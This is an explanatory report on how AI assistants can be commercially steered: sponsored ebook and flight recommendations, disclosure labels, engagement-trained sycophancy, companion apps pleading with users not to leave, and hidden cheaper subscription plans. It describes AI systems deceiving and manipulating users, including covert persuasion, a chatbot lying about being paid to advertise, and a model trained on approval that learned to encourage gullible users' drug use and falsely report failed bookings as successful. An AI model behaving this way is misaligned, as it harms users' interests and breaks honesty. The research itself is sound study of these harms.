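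In September 2026, Li tested GPT-6 Sol on a subtler kind of steering, in which the sponsor influences only the question that the assistant asks. One copy of the model asked a simulated shopper a question about two products. Another copy, which didn't know about any sponsor, then recommended a product based on the answer. When Li told the first copy only that the platform would benefit from one of the products and that it should still be helpful, the second copy recommended the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases, the same as with neutral instructions. When Li told the first copy to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the second copy recommended the sponsored product in 70% of cases. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off and none ended up better off.

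The first result is mildly encouraging, because even a soft commercial hint swayed most of the models in the flight test. But choosing a question is a different task from choosing a flight, and Li's shoppers were simulated, with invented preferences, so GPT-6 Sol might still recommend the expensive flight to Mumbai.

The second result shows how difficult this kind of steering would be to catch. In one of Li's examples, headphones A are much better on one feature, B are more comfortable, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers both answer comfort, and both are recommended B. This is right for the shopper who cares most about comfort, but the other cares most about the feature the assistant never mentioned and would have been better off with A. The two conversations are identical, and every statement in them is honest.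 Li also had a second model judge 20 steered conversations. It rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers, although it also flagged every conversation for failing to ask about the relevant trade-off. Li could tell which shoppers had lost out only because he had written down their preferences in advance, which an auditor of a real shop could not do.

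## Do people notice paid steering, and does labelling it protect them?

The experiments on flights and payday loans measured how models replied to invented customers, so they can't show whether real people follow the advice, notice the steering or choose better when a label warns them. A few researchers have now tested this on real users, and older experiments on human advisers help explain the results.

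### Choosing an ebook

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

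Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of the results, without a label.
- **Chat, placement only:** a chatbot recommended books, with the sponsored ones first, and described every book in its original catalogue wording.
- **Chat, persuasion:** the page looked the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
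- **Chat, persuasion with labels:** the chatbot had the same aim, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Chat, hidden persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly enough that they wouldn't notice.

Each chat participant talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did not differ significantly.

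| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first had little effect. People using search chose them at a rate close enough to 20% to be chance, and the difference between search and placement-only chat was not statistically significant. Instructing the same kind of chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the rate for the same books. So a chatbot that describes all the products in the same neutral way is not much riskier than a search page.

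### What shoppers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they thought the system had been biased or had promoted anything. Those who said yes then picked out the products they thought it had favoured. The detection score is the share of those products that were sponsored, and participants who said no scored zero.

In the unlabelled persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Those who did identified the books the chatbot was pushing with an average accuracy of 80.1%, and multiplying the two figures gives the score of 17.9%. Most people's difficulty was therefore in suspecting bias at all, rather than in identifying the favoured books.

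Hidden persuasion roughly halved the detection score, but it also lowered the imaginary sponsors' sales rate by about 20 percentage points, to 40.7%. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might still think this worthwhile, since the rate with search was far lower.

The labelled group scored only 35.1%, even though they had read a warning and seen labels throughout. The question was about bias, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people saw the word "Sponsored" but didn't conclude from it that the chatbot's recommendations were biased.

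### Did people want the books they chose?

An assistant that steers people towards books they enjoy hasn't done them much harm. To test this, the researchers offered each participant $1 in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences among the five groups. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the ebooks and paid out the cover price instead, but nobody knew this at the time.)

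This result shows that people valued the books they were steered to about as much as other participants valued theirs. Salvi and colleagues also read it as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money. That seems too strong, since most participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so few can have been very attached to their choice.

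The design partly explains this. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back the five books that best matched the request, and the software picked one of them at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was usually a reasonable match. But a real sponsor might be paying for promotion because its product is overpriced, like the $1,350 flight in the earlier example.

The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven or eight of those who had kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with placement-only chat, where the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade anyone, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group, so some people seem to dislike finding any paid placement in a chatbot.

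### Why the labels did so little

With labels and a warning, 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference is not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the labelled group took part two to three weeks after the unlabelled one.

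The transcripts suggest a reason. The chatbots praised sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language nearly every time, and wrote on average 67 more words about them than about the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes much more often. They gave the other books caveats or flat descriptions that read like genre labels. The chatbots rarely stated outright falsehoods.

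Salvi and colleagues found that, of these techniques, adding caveats to the unsponsored books was most strongly associated with successful persuasion. All else equal, people were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both kinds alike. Flat descriptions of the unsponsored books came next, at 19 points, followed by personalisation, at 12. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own techniques and may have used more of them on people who were already interested. The praise was so common that the researchers could not tell whether it mattered.

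If the correlations are a good guide, the labels were attached to the wrong text. When the sponsored book is labelled, readers have a reason to doubt the praise for it, but not a lukewarm sentence about another book. They may even take the missing label as a sign that the sentence is impartial. The chatbots used almost exactly the same techniques with labels as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship itself as a mark of quality.

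### Ads inside a cover letter

People half expect a sales pitch when they shop. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ads in a chatbot that people were using for other tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. One chatbot had no ads, another worked ads into its replies without a label, and a third did the same but put a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of any reply with an ad. Half the participants used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people.

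The ad system guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and told the model to mention it subtly. Someone who asked for an exercise routine might get one that included the MyFitnessPal app. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

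More surprisingly, people using GPT-4o rated the chatbot with hidden ads as more credible and more helpful than the one with no ads. Some had mistaken the advertisers' links for cited sources. The labelled version scored lower than the hidden one on every quality in the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 worked the ads in more clumsily, and its users had the most negative view of the products. The groups had only 30 people each and both models are now old, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But if the pattern holds, a provider would get better ratings by running hidden ads than by running none, and would lower its ratings by labelling them. Few companies would label ads voluntarily under those conditions, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them.

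In *Ads That Talk Back*, about half of the people shown labelled ads noticed the label. No more than four clicked on it to learn why they were seeing the ad (two, according to slides on the published version). Roughly 18 people put questions or complaints to the chatbot. For example, they asked it to remove the part about Nike, or asked if it was advertising to them. One participant wrote "It LIED to me" because the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. So people do look for disclosure in the conversation, but a false answer leaves them worse informed than if they hadn't asked.

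A label on the reply can also disappear when the user copies the text. One participant who wanted a cover letter got a paragraph about their creative hobbies that promoted Canva, a design service. If someone pasted such a letter into a job application without the "Sponsored" link, the employer would read the ad as the applicant's own opinion.

### Do ads make the answers worse?

Tang and colleagues also ran standard tests on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, with and without the advertising instructions. With them, its score fell by 2.4 percentage points on general knowledge, 2.6 on programming and less than one on two sets of maths problems. It rose slightly on reading comprehension and difficult science questions. These results are too mixed to support the slides' summary that ads make models "dumber" by 2 to 3%, and some of the tests used only 70 to 250 questions.

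Another test, in which GPT-4o graded whole replies, showed a clearer loss. The version with ads got lower marks in every category. The ads did little damage to the facts but made the replies worse answers, in a way a person might call padding. The human participants who rated hidden ads favourably either didn't mind the padding or mistook it for extra help.

### Where people would put the ads

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 18,000 human judgments on where an ad should go. It used 258 conversations, each with a fixed answer and a matching ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions in pairs, once with the ad unlabelled and once with it marked as sponsored.

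People least liked seeing an ad before the answer, whether or not it was labelled. They preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer and labelled ads after it. Ai and colleagues' estimates imply that, among people who had a preference between those two positions, only about 56% favoured late in the answer when the ad was unlabelled, and only about 59% favoured after the answer when it was labelled.

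An ad within an answer interrupts the text more when it is labelled. If a company asked users which version they preferred, their feedback would therefore favour blending unlabelled ads into the answer, where they are hardest to recognise, but keeping labelled ads separate. People also said they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad if it came after the answer, so the company wouldn't have to choose between clicks and user satisfaction. A labelling rule could thus improve ad design even if most users never read the labels.

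The study did not compare an answer containing an ad with the same answer without one, or include a choice between labelled and unlabelled ads. It shows where people would put an ad they have to accept, but not how much they mind it.

### How honesty can backfire

Disclosure was the standard remedy for conflicts of interest long before chatbots. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, observes that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on it, in fields as different as medicine and accounting. The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from experiments in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar.

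*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Each guesser received an estimate from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high, and only some of their guessers were told this. Those who were told corrected for the bias, but not by enough, and advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed.

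This can leave the listener worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser with a secret conflict claims it holds $24, and the listener takes off $1 out of caution and guesses $23. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser claims $28. The listener, now more suspicious, takes off $3 and guesses $25, which is further from the truth than $23.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice can inflate it in advance. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have given fair warning feel free to act in their own interest.

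The effect on advisers is better established than the harm to listeners. When Sah (2019) repeated the 2011 study, she found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. This is a weak defence of disclosure, because disclosure is supposed to make listeners discount biased advice.

The adviser's half of this probably does not carry over to AI. The chatbots in the ebook experiment did not push harder when their recommendations were labelled, and a language model has no obvious need for moral permission. But people write the model's instructions, and a manager who has labelled a product "Sponsored" may feel more comfortable telling the model to sell it hard, though nobody has tested this.

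Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews research on laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including cheap generics. A 2012 federal law barely changed the average payment but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. These laws changed the behaviour of the people with the conflict of interest, for better and for worse, whether or not any patient looked up the payments.

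Defenders of disclosure reply that laboratory experiments leave out the feedback, penalties and professional norms that restrain real advisers. Deck and Tracy gave the advisers in their experiment a reputation to protect, and conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Their conclusion depends on clients finding out who advised them well, which an assistant's users often can't do.

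Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object to the more hopeful experiments on different grounds, arguing that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the set-up makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is seldom that obvious, and a chatbot's recommendation usually consists of true statements about a decent product.

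### Would better disclosure help?

Disclosure could improve on a blue link in the corner of a reply by coming at a better moment, in clearer words or in a separate place. Users could also get a second opinion. The experiments give some idea of how much each change might help.

Better timing of disclosures doesn't look promising on its own. In the ebook experiment, people got a warning before they began and labels while they chose, and neither made a significant difference. Repeating the disclosure just before payment, when the user can compare the product with an alternative, might still help, but the experiment did not test this.

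There is more reason to think that wording matters. When the researchers revealed the sponsored books at the end, people who had seen the labels all along were just as likely to change their minds as people who hadn't. The labelled group probably already knew which books were sponsored, so they must have learned something else from the explanation. "Sponsored" only means that somebody paid. A franker notice, such as "This chatbot has instructions to talk you into this book and to play down the others," might well protect people better. But a company willing to display that notice would have little reason to keep such instructions.

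People who ask a chatbot about its sponsors should also get a true answer in the chat. Tang and colleagues recommend building ad controls into the conversation, where their participants looked for them. But this relies on the assistant to report its own conflicts of interest, and in the flight tests most models didn't disclose the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsor's flight unasked.

A second opinion protects users more than a label does, because it changes what they compare. In the replication of the flight study, asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. The ebook results fit this well. Shoppers who read the catalogue's own descriptions instead of the chatbot's pitch chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, 34 points less than with persuasion. That drop is about six times the one that came with labels. A shop could give everyone this protection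 by showing each product's standard description and price next to the assistant's text. Users who have to ask for it will get it only if they already suspect something, and fewer than one in four in the unlabelled persuasion group did.

### A label beside the answer or inside it

When a labelled ad sits below the answer, as in ChatGPT, the user can see where the paid part starts, ignore it and still have a complete answer. She doesn't need to estimate how biased the ad is, which is the step people got wrong with the coin jars. None of these experiments tested labels on ads of this kind, so the evidence for this format is indirect. Placement without persuasion changed few choices, and readers preferred labelled ads to come after the answer.

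When the paid recommendation is part of the advice, there is no such edge. Suppose the price-comparison site in the earlier example had put "Sponsored" next to the $30 phone plan. The woman would know that the network was paying, but she still wouldn't know that the $12 plan existed. To protect herself, she would have to work out what an unpaid adviser would have told her, and if she could do that she wouldn't need the assistant. The label would still give her a reason to look elsewhere, which helps somewhat, especially if a regulator or a journalist follows it up.

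Labels are therefore a reasonable safeguard for separate ads but a weak one for paid advice. Tang and colleagues would go further and restrict advertising itself on subjects such as health. Even an accurate label on a separate ad can mislead, because it implies that everything outside the ad is independent, which the user can't see. If the provider has also biased the answer, the label will make that answer look more trustworthy than it is.

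## What happens when an assistant is built to hold attention?

A company can make money from an assistant's users without recommending anything to them. If the assistant carries ads, every extra message is another chance to show one. Subscribers who come back daily are also more likely to renew. Companies track time spent, messages sent and return visits as measures of engagement. A "Sponsored" label can't warn users about a reply designed only to keep the conversation going, because no seller has paid for it.

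The incentive to hold attention is weaker for a provider that earns its money from flat-fee subscriptions, because it cares more about renewals than about time spent chatting. Companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant, have a stronger reason to keep people talking. Many earn money from ads, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that longer use helps them earn from all three.

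### How a model learns to please

Nobody at the company has to ask for manipulation. A model can pick it up through an ordinary process of improvement:

1. The assistant talks to many users, and its replies vary a little.
2. The company records a sign of success, such as a thumbs up, a longer chat or a return visit.
3. It trains the model to produce more replies like the successful ones, or tests several versions and keeps the one that scores best.
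4. It releases the new version and starts again.

Small differences in user approval add up over repeated training. Suppose 10% of a model's replies flatter the user, and users give a thumbs up to 70% of the flattering replies and 60% of the plain ones. If each round of training reweights the two kinds by their approval rates, the odds of a flattering reply grow by a factor of 7/6 each time, and after fifteen rounds more than half of the replies are flattering.

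Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this process with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the replies. Their training method needs only a thumbs up or down for each conversation, which is the kind of data companies get for free. They tried four settings:

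- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
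- **Politics:** users revealed their opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has about three times as many parameters as Llama.

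### Finding the few who can be exploited

Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug problem presumably don't want it to encourage their drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, and a few gullible ones rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

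Invented figures show why training leads a model to encourage only gullible users. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 50% of sound ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 70%. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs up 69.6% of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6%. A model that encourages the gullible users and gives everyone else sound advice gets 70.4%, the highest possible score. Its average rating would rise by less than one percentage point, so the company would have no obvious reason to look for a problem.

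The model in the experiment had background notes on each user that hinted at who was gullible, though Williams and colleagues report that the result also holds without those hints. An assistant that remembers past conversations would have plenty of similar information.

The usual remedies did not work well. Adding standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more. But in the booking setting, the filtered model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, a behavior that is harder to catch. Public tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users regardless of the truth, often showed no change in the harmful models.

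When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always defended the harmful reply as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply. Still, libertarian paternalists justify steering people in the same way, and the model gave this justification after training that rewarded only approval. An assistant's stated concern for its user is therefore poor evidence for the benevolence premise.

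These experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They also trained the model on approval rather than time spent. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not what any company's assistant has learned.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

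On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

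OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, 2025). This fits the process described above. People liked the replies when they read them, and any harm came later.

The episode doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to make people chat for longer. It withdrew the update within days and promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to discourage sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But users caught the problem partly because the change was sudden and they could compare the new ChatGPT with the previous week's version. A gradual drift, or a change that affected only 2% of users, would have been harder to notice.

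### Two catalogues of patterns

An assistant can hold a user's attention by flattering her, ending each reply with another question or a teaser, putting emotional pressure on her when she wants to leave, or inviting her into something that feels like a close relationship. Two recent catalogues cover these techniques and many others, such as hidden advertising and excessive data collection.

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) compiled a catalogue of dark patterns for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. They reviewed existing lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology, and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots. The catalogue is broad, but some entries are warnings about what might happen. For instance, they had no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, and nobody had yet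 seen a chatbot threaten to delete a user's shared history unless the user paid.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a shorter list of 11 patterns. They started from earlier research and revised the list against 482 reported incidents involving chatbots or language models, so it reflects real cases more closely. They also showed examples to 34 people to see who would notice the patterns.

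| Way of holding attention | Joshi and colleagues' term | Shi and colleagues' term | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Sycophancy | Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Needless length and follow-up questions | Auto-play / infinite scroll | Interaction padding | 19 of 34 |
| Guilt or pleading | Agents playing on emotions / confirm-shaming | No separate category | Not tested |
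| Simulated friendship or romance | Playacting | Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | 31 of 34 |

Both catalogues count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it. This is sensible for systems that can learn to manipulate by accident, but it makes overcounting easy. Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui design, and both assistants asked for the layout and dimensions of the home. The catalogue classifies these questions as "privacy Zuckering", which means getting people to share more than they intended. A human decorator would need the same measurements. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful, and say the danger lies in persistent requests from a chatbot designed to keep people talking.

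Their example of a teaser is harder to defend. ChatGPT held back part of its answer and offered to reveal it if the user wanted. If the information was worth having, it could have gone in the reply. Replika, a companion app, rewards people who log in on consecutive days with virtual currency for changing their companion's clothes or personality. These rewards have even less to do with the quality of the conversation.

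### What people notice, and whom they blame

Shi and colleagues studied regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each of 11 short conversations, participants read two possible replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, and said whether either seemed manipulative.

Participants were good at spotting replies that broke a strong social rule. Nearly all objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, or when one recommended Amazon products to someone who had only asked about bedroom lighting. But they often mistook flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. One participant found this "heart-warming" until she read the alternative reply, which recommended talking to a doctor.

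People in ordinary life probably notice less than this, because participants saw a harmless reply next to each manipulative one and an interviewer asked them about manipulation every time. The totals are also inconsistent. Shi and colleagues give an overall recognition rate of 83%, but also say the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer explained it.

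Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of the cases where they recognised a dark pattern. The figure was 3% for product promotion and 32% for flattery. One participant wanted a definite, high estimate of their IQ even though they didn't entirely believe it. Someone who knows a compliment is inflated and enjoys it anyway comes close to endorsing the design, so calling every such reply manipulation would be a stretch.

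Participants disagreed about who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot supplied what looked like invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six thought users were responsible for falling for flattery. People seem to blame the company when they can imagine someone deciding on the behaviour, and the model when it looks like a malfunction.

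That distinction excuses companies too easily. A company that trains on user approval has chosen what to reward, even if it didn't foresee the result. Joshi and colleagues add that some patterns appear on only some platforms, which suggests that design choices matter even when the behaviour comes from the model.

### How companion apps say goodbye

The best evidence of such differences comes from the moment a user tries to leave. Unlike website visitors, some chatbot users say goodbye, which lets the app detect that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations and found farewells in 12% to 23% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones.

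They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used it.

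The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Around a fifth of the manipulative replies, or 8% of all replies from the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot acted as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, sometimes by describing itself physically holding on to them.

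Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, so its result fits the idea that income drives the behaviour. But it is a single app, and the researchers picked it because they expected it to behave well. Among the other five, the pattern is less clear. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet they include both the highest and the lowest rates. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and creators may have made some of these clingy on purpose.

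### Does it keep people talking?

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each person then said goodbye, and Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

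| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further time | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

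All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14 times. They report that the most effective reply led people to send nearly 16 times as many messages but stay only about six times as long, a difference of 82 seconds. Some of the extra messages are unavoidable, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back.

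Still, few of those extra messages seem to show that people had decided to stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and some reassured Jessie. After Jessie described holding on to one person's arm, that person offered to come back after eight in the evening.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the curiosity hook with an ordinary goodbye. People who got the hook were more curious about what the chatbot would say, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than the others did. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship. Everyone in these experiments was a paid participant talking to a chatbot that was new to them, so the results may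 not apply to people who have talked to a companion for a year.

The last column of the table gives little reason to rely on competition to protect users. The curiosity hook held people longest without making them more likely to say they would drop the app, whereas pleading and grabbing put them off. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern likewise raised sales without a backlash. A company that tests different goodbyes and keeps the most profitable one would therefore tend to end up with the curiosity hook.

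### Testing models in bulk

Reading replies by hand is slow, and the results may be out of date after the model's next update. *DarkBench* (2025) is an attempt to automate the work for language models, covering patterns such as brand bias and sycophancy. According to Shi and colleagues, it combines handwritten example prompts with others produced with a language model's help, and another language model judges the replies. Anyone can rerun the test on a new model.

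The doubts about such benchmarks are mostly about the judging. Shi and colleagues object that a model's verdict can't show whether people notice a dark pattern or how they perceive it. Williams and colleagues found that model judges recognised open encouragement of harm but could miss subtler steering. DarkBench also acknowledges that its choice of patterns and prompts may reflect its creators' assumptions about users, and a fixed set of prompts would miss a model that misbehaves only with the users it has learned to exploit. A good score is therefore much weaker evidence than a bad one.

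### The case for the providers

People may use an assistant for a long time because it helps them. A student who spends two hours with one may have learned a lot of chemistry, and a lonely person may have had the best conversation of her week. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Joshi and colleagues cite it alongside a study in which extensive use increased loneliness, so the benefit may depend on both what the chatbot does and how much people use it.

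A companion can be warm without manipulating people into staying. Jessie's ordinary goodbye, which wished people a calm and peaceful day, was the friendliest of the six replies, and most people left straight afterwards. But a provider that trains a model to be warmer may also get effects it doesn't want. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that making models warmer also made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who sounded vulnerable.

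Providers can also argue that they don't train their assistants to maximise time spent. OpenAI describes its goal for ChatGPT as helping people explore ideas, make decisions and envision possibilities, and idle chat costs it money when users pay a flat subscription. But even if a provider doesn't train on time spent, its assistant can learn harmful behaviour from other signals. Williams and colleagues' model received no information about time and still learned to manipulate, and OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. A useful assurance would cover every signal that a company uses to train its models or to choose between versions.

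People's attachment to a chatbot is ambiguous too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users who had grown close to it were distressed. Joshi and colleagues quote one, from Mashable, who called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". This distress could mean that the model was valuable to them or that it had made them dependent on it, and we couldn't tell which from the hours they spent with it.

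### Telling value from manipulation

The most direct way to test whether teasers and follow-up offers are useful or only hold attention is for a provider to switch them off for a random half of its users for a few months. If the features are useful, the people without them should finish fewer of the tasks they came with, complain more or cancel more often. If the features only hold attention, time spent would fall and nothing else would get worse. The provider could also ask both groups, some days later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent. De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed without expecting more enjoyment, which points towards manipulation, but they asked only about the moment of leaving.

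Such a trial would have to report results for heavy users and people in distress separately, because an average can hide serious harm to a small group, as the 2% experiment showed. Internal records would also be useful. If they showed that a company tested a version that brought people back more often but solved no more of their problems, and released it anyway, that would be strong evidence of the company's aims.

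Outsiders can't run these trials, but they can repeat the goodbye test. De Freitas and colleagues left out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT to focus on apps that sell a relationship. Outsiders could send the same 200 goodbyes to each new version of an assistant, before and after its provider introduces ads, to see whether its replies change.

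## How do assistants push upgrades and make leaving hard?

Unlike a chatbot conversation, which ends when the user says goodbye, a subscription keeps charging her until she cancels it. The assistant's provider may want to sell her a more expensive plan and keep her on it. A phone network or streaming service may want an assistant to handle her cancellation and talk her out of it. Regulators have described in some detail how Microsoft sold its assistant, Copilot. The best records of a company making it hard to cancel come from Amazon Prime. Prime used ordinary web pages, so the records show how a company can slow people down but not what a chatbot would add.

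### Microsoft's unmentioned plan

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. A Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year, and a Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft told existing subscribers in a blog post and two emails. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), these messages gave people the impression that they had to pay the new price or cancel.

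Microsoft subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot. To find it, they had to open the subscriptions section of their account and select "Cancel subscription", because only the next page offered the plan. In October 2025 the ACCC took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers and had deliberately hidden the Classic plan to keep more of them on the more expensive plans.

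Companies usually obstruct people who try to cancel, but here those people were offered a cheaper plan, while everyone who stayed put paid more. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said many people would not lightly cancel software they depend on. Those who needed it most were therefore probably the least likely to find the cheaper plan. Switching to that plan was easy once a customer knew it existed, and finding out was nearly all of the difficulty. If one in four of the 2.7 million customers would have chosen Classic, and each lost only the smaller price difference of A$40 a year, together they overpaid by A$27 million a year.

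### The apology and the defence

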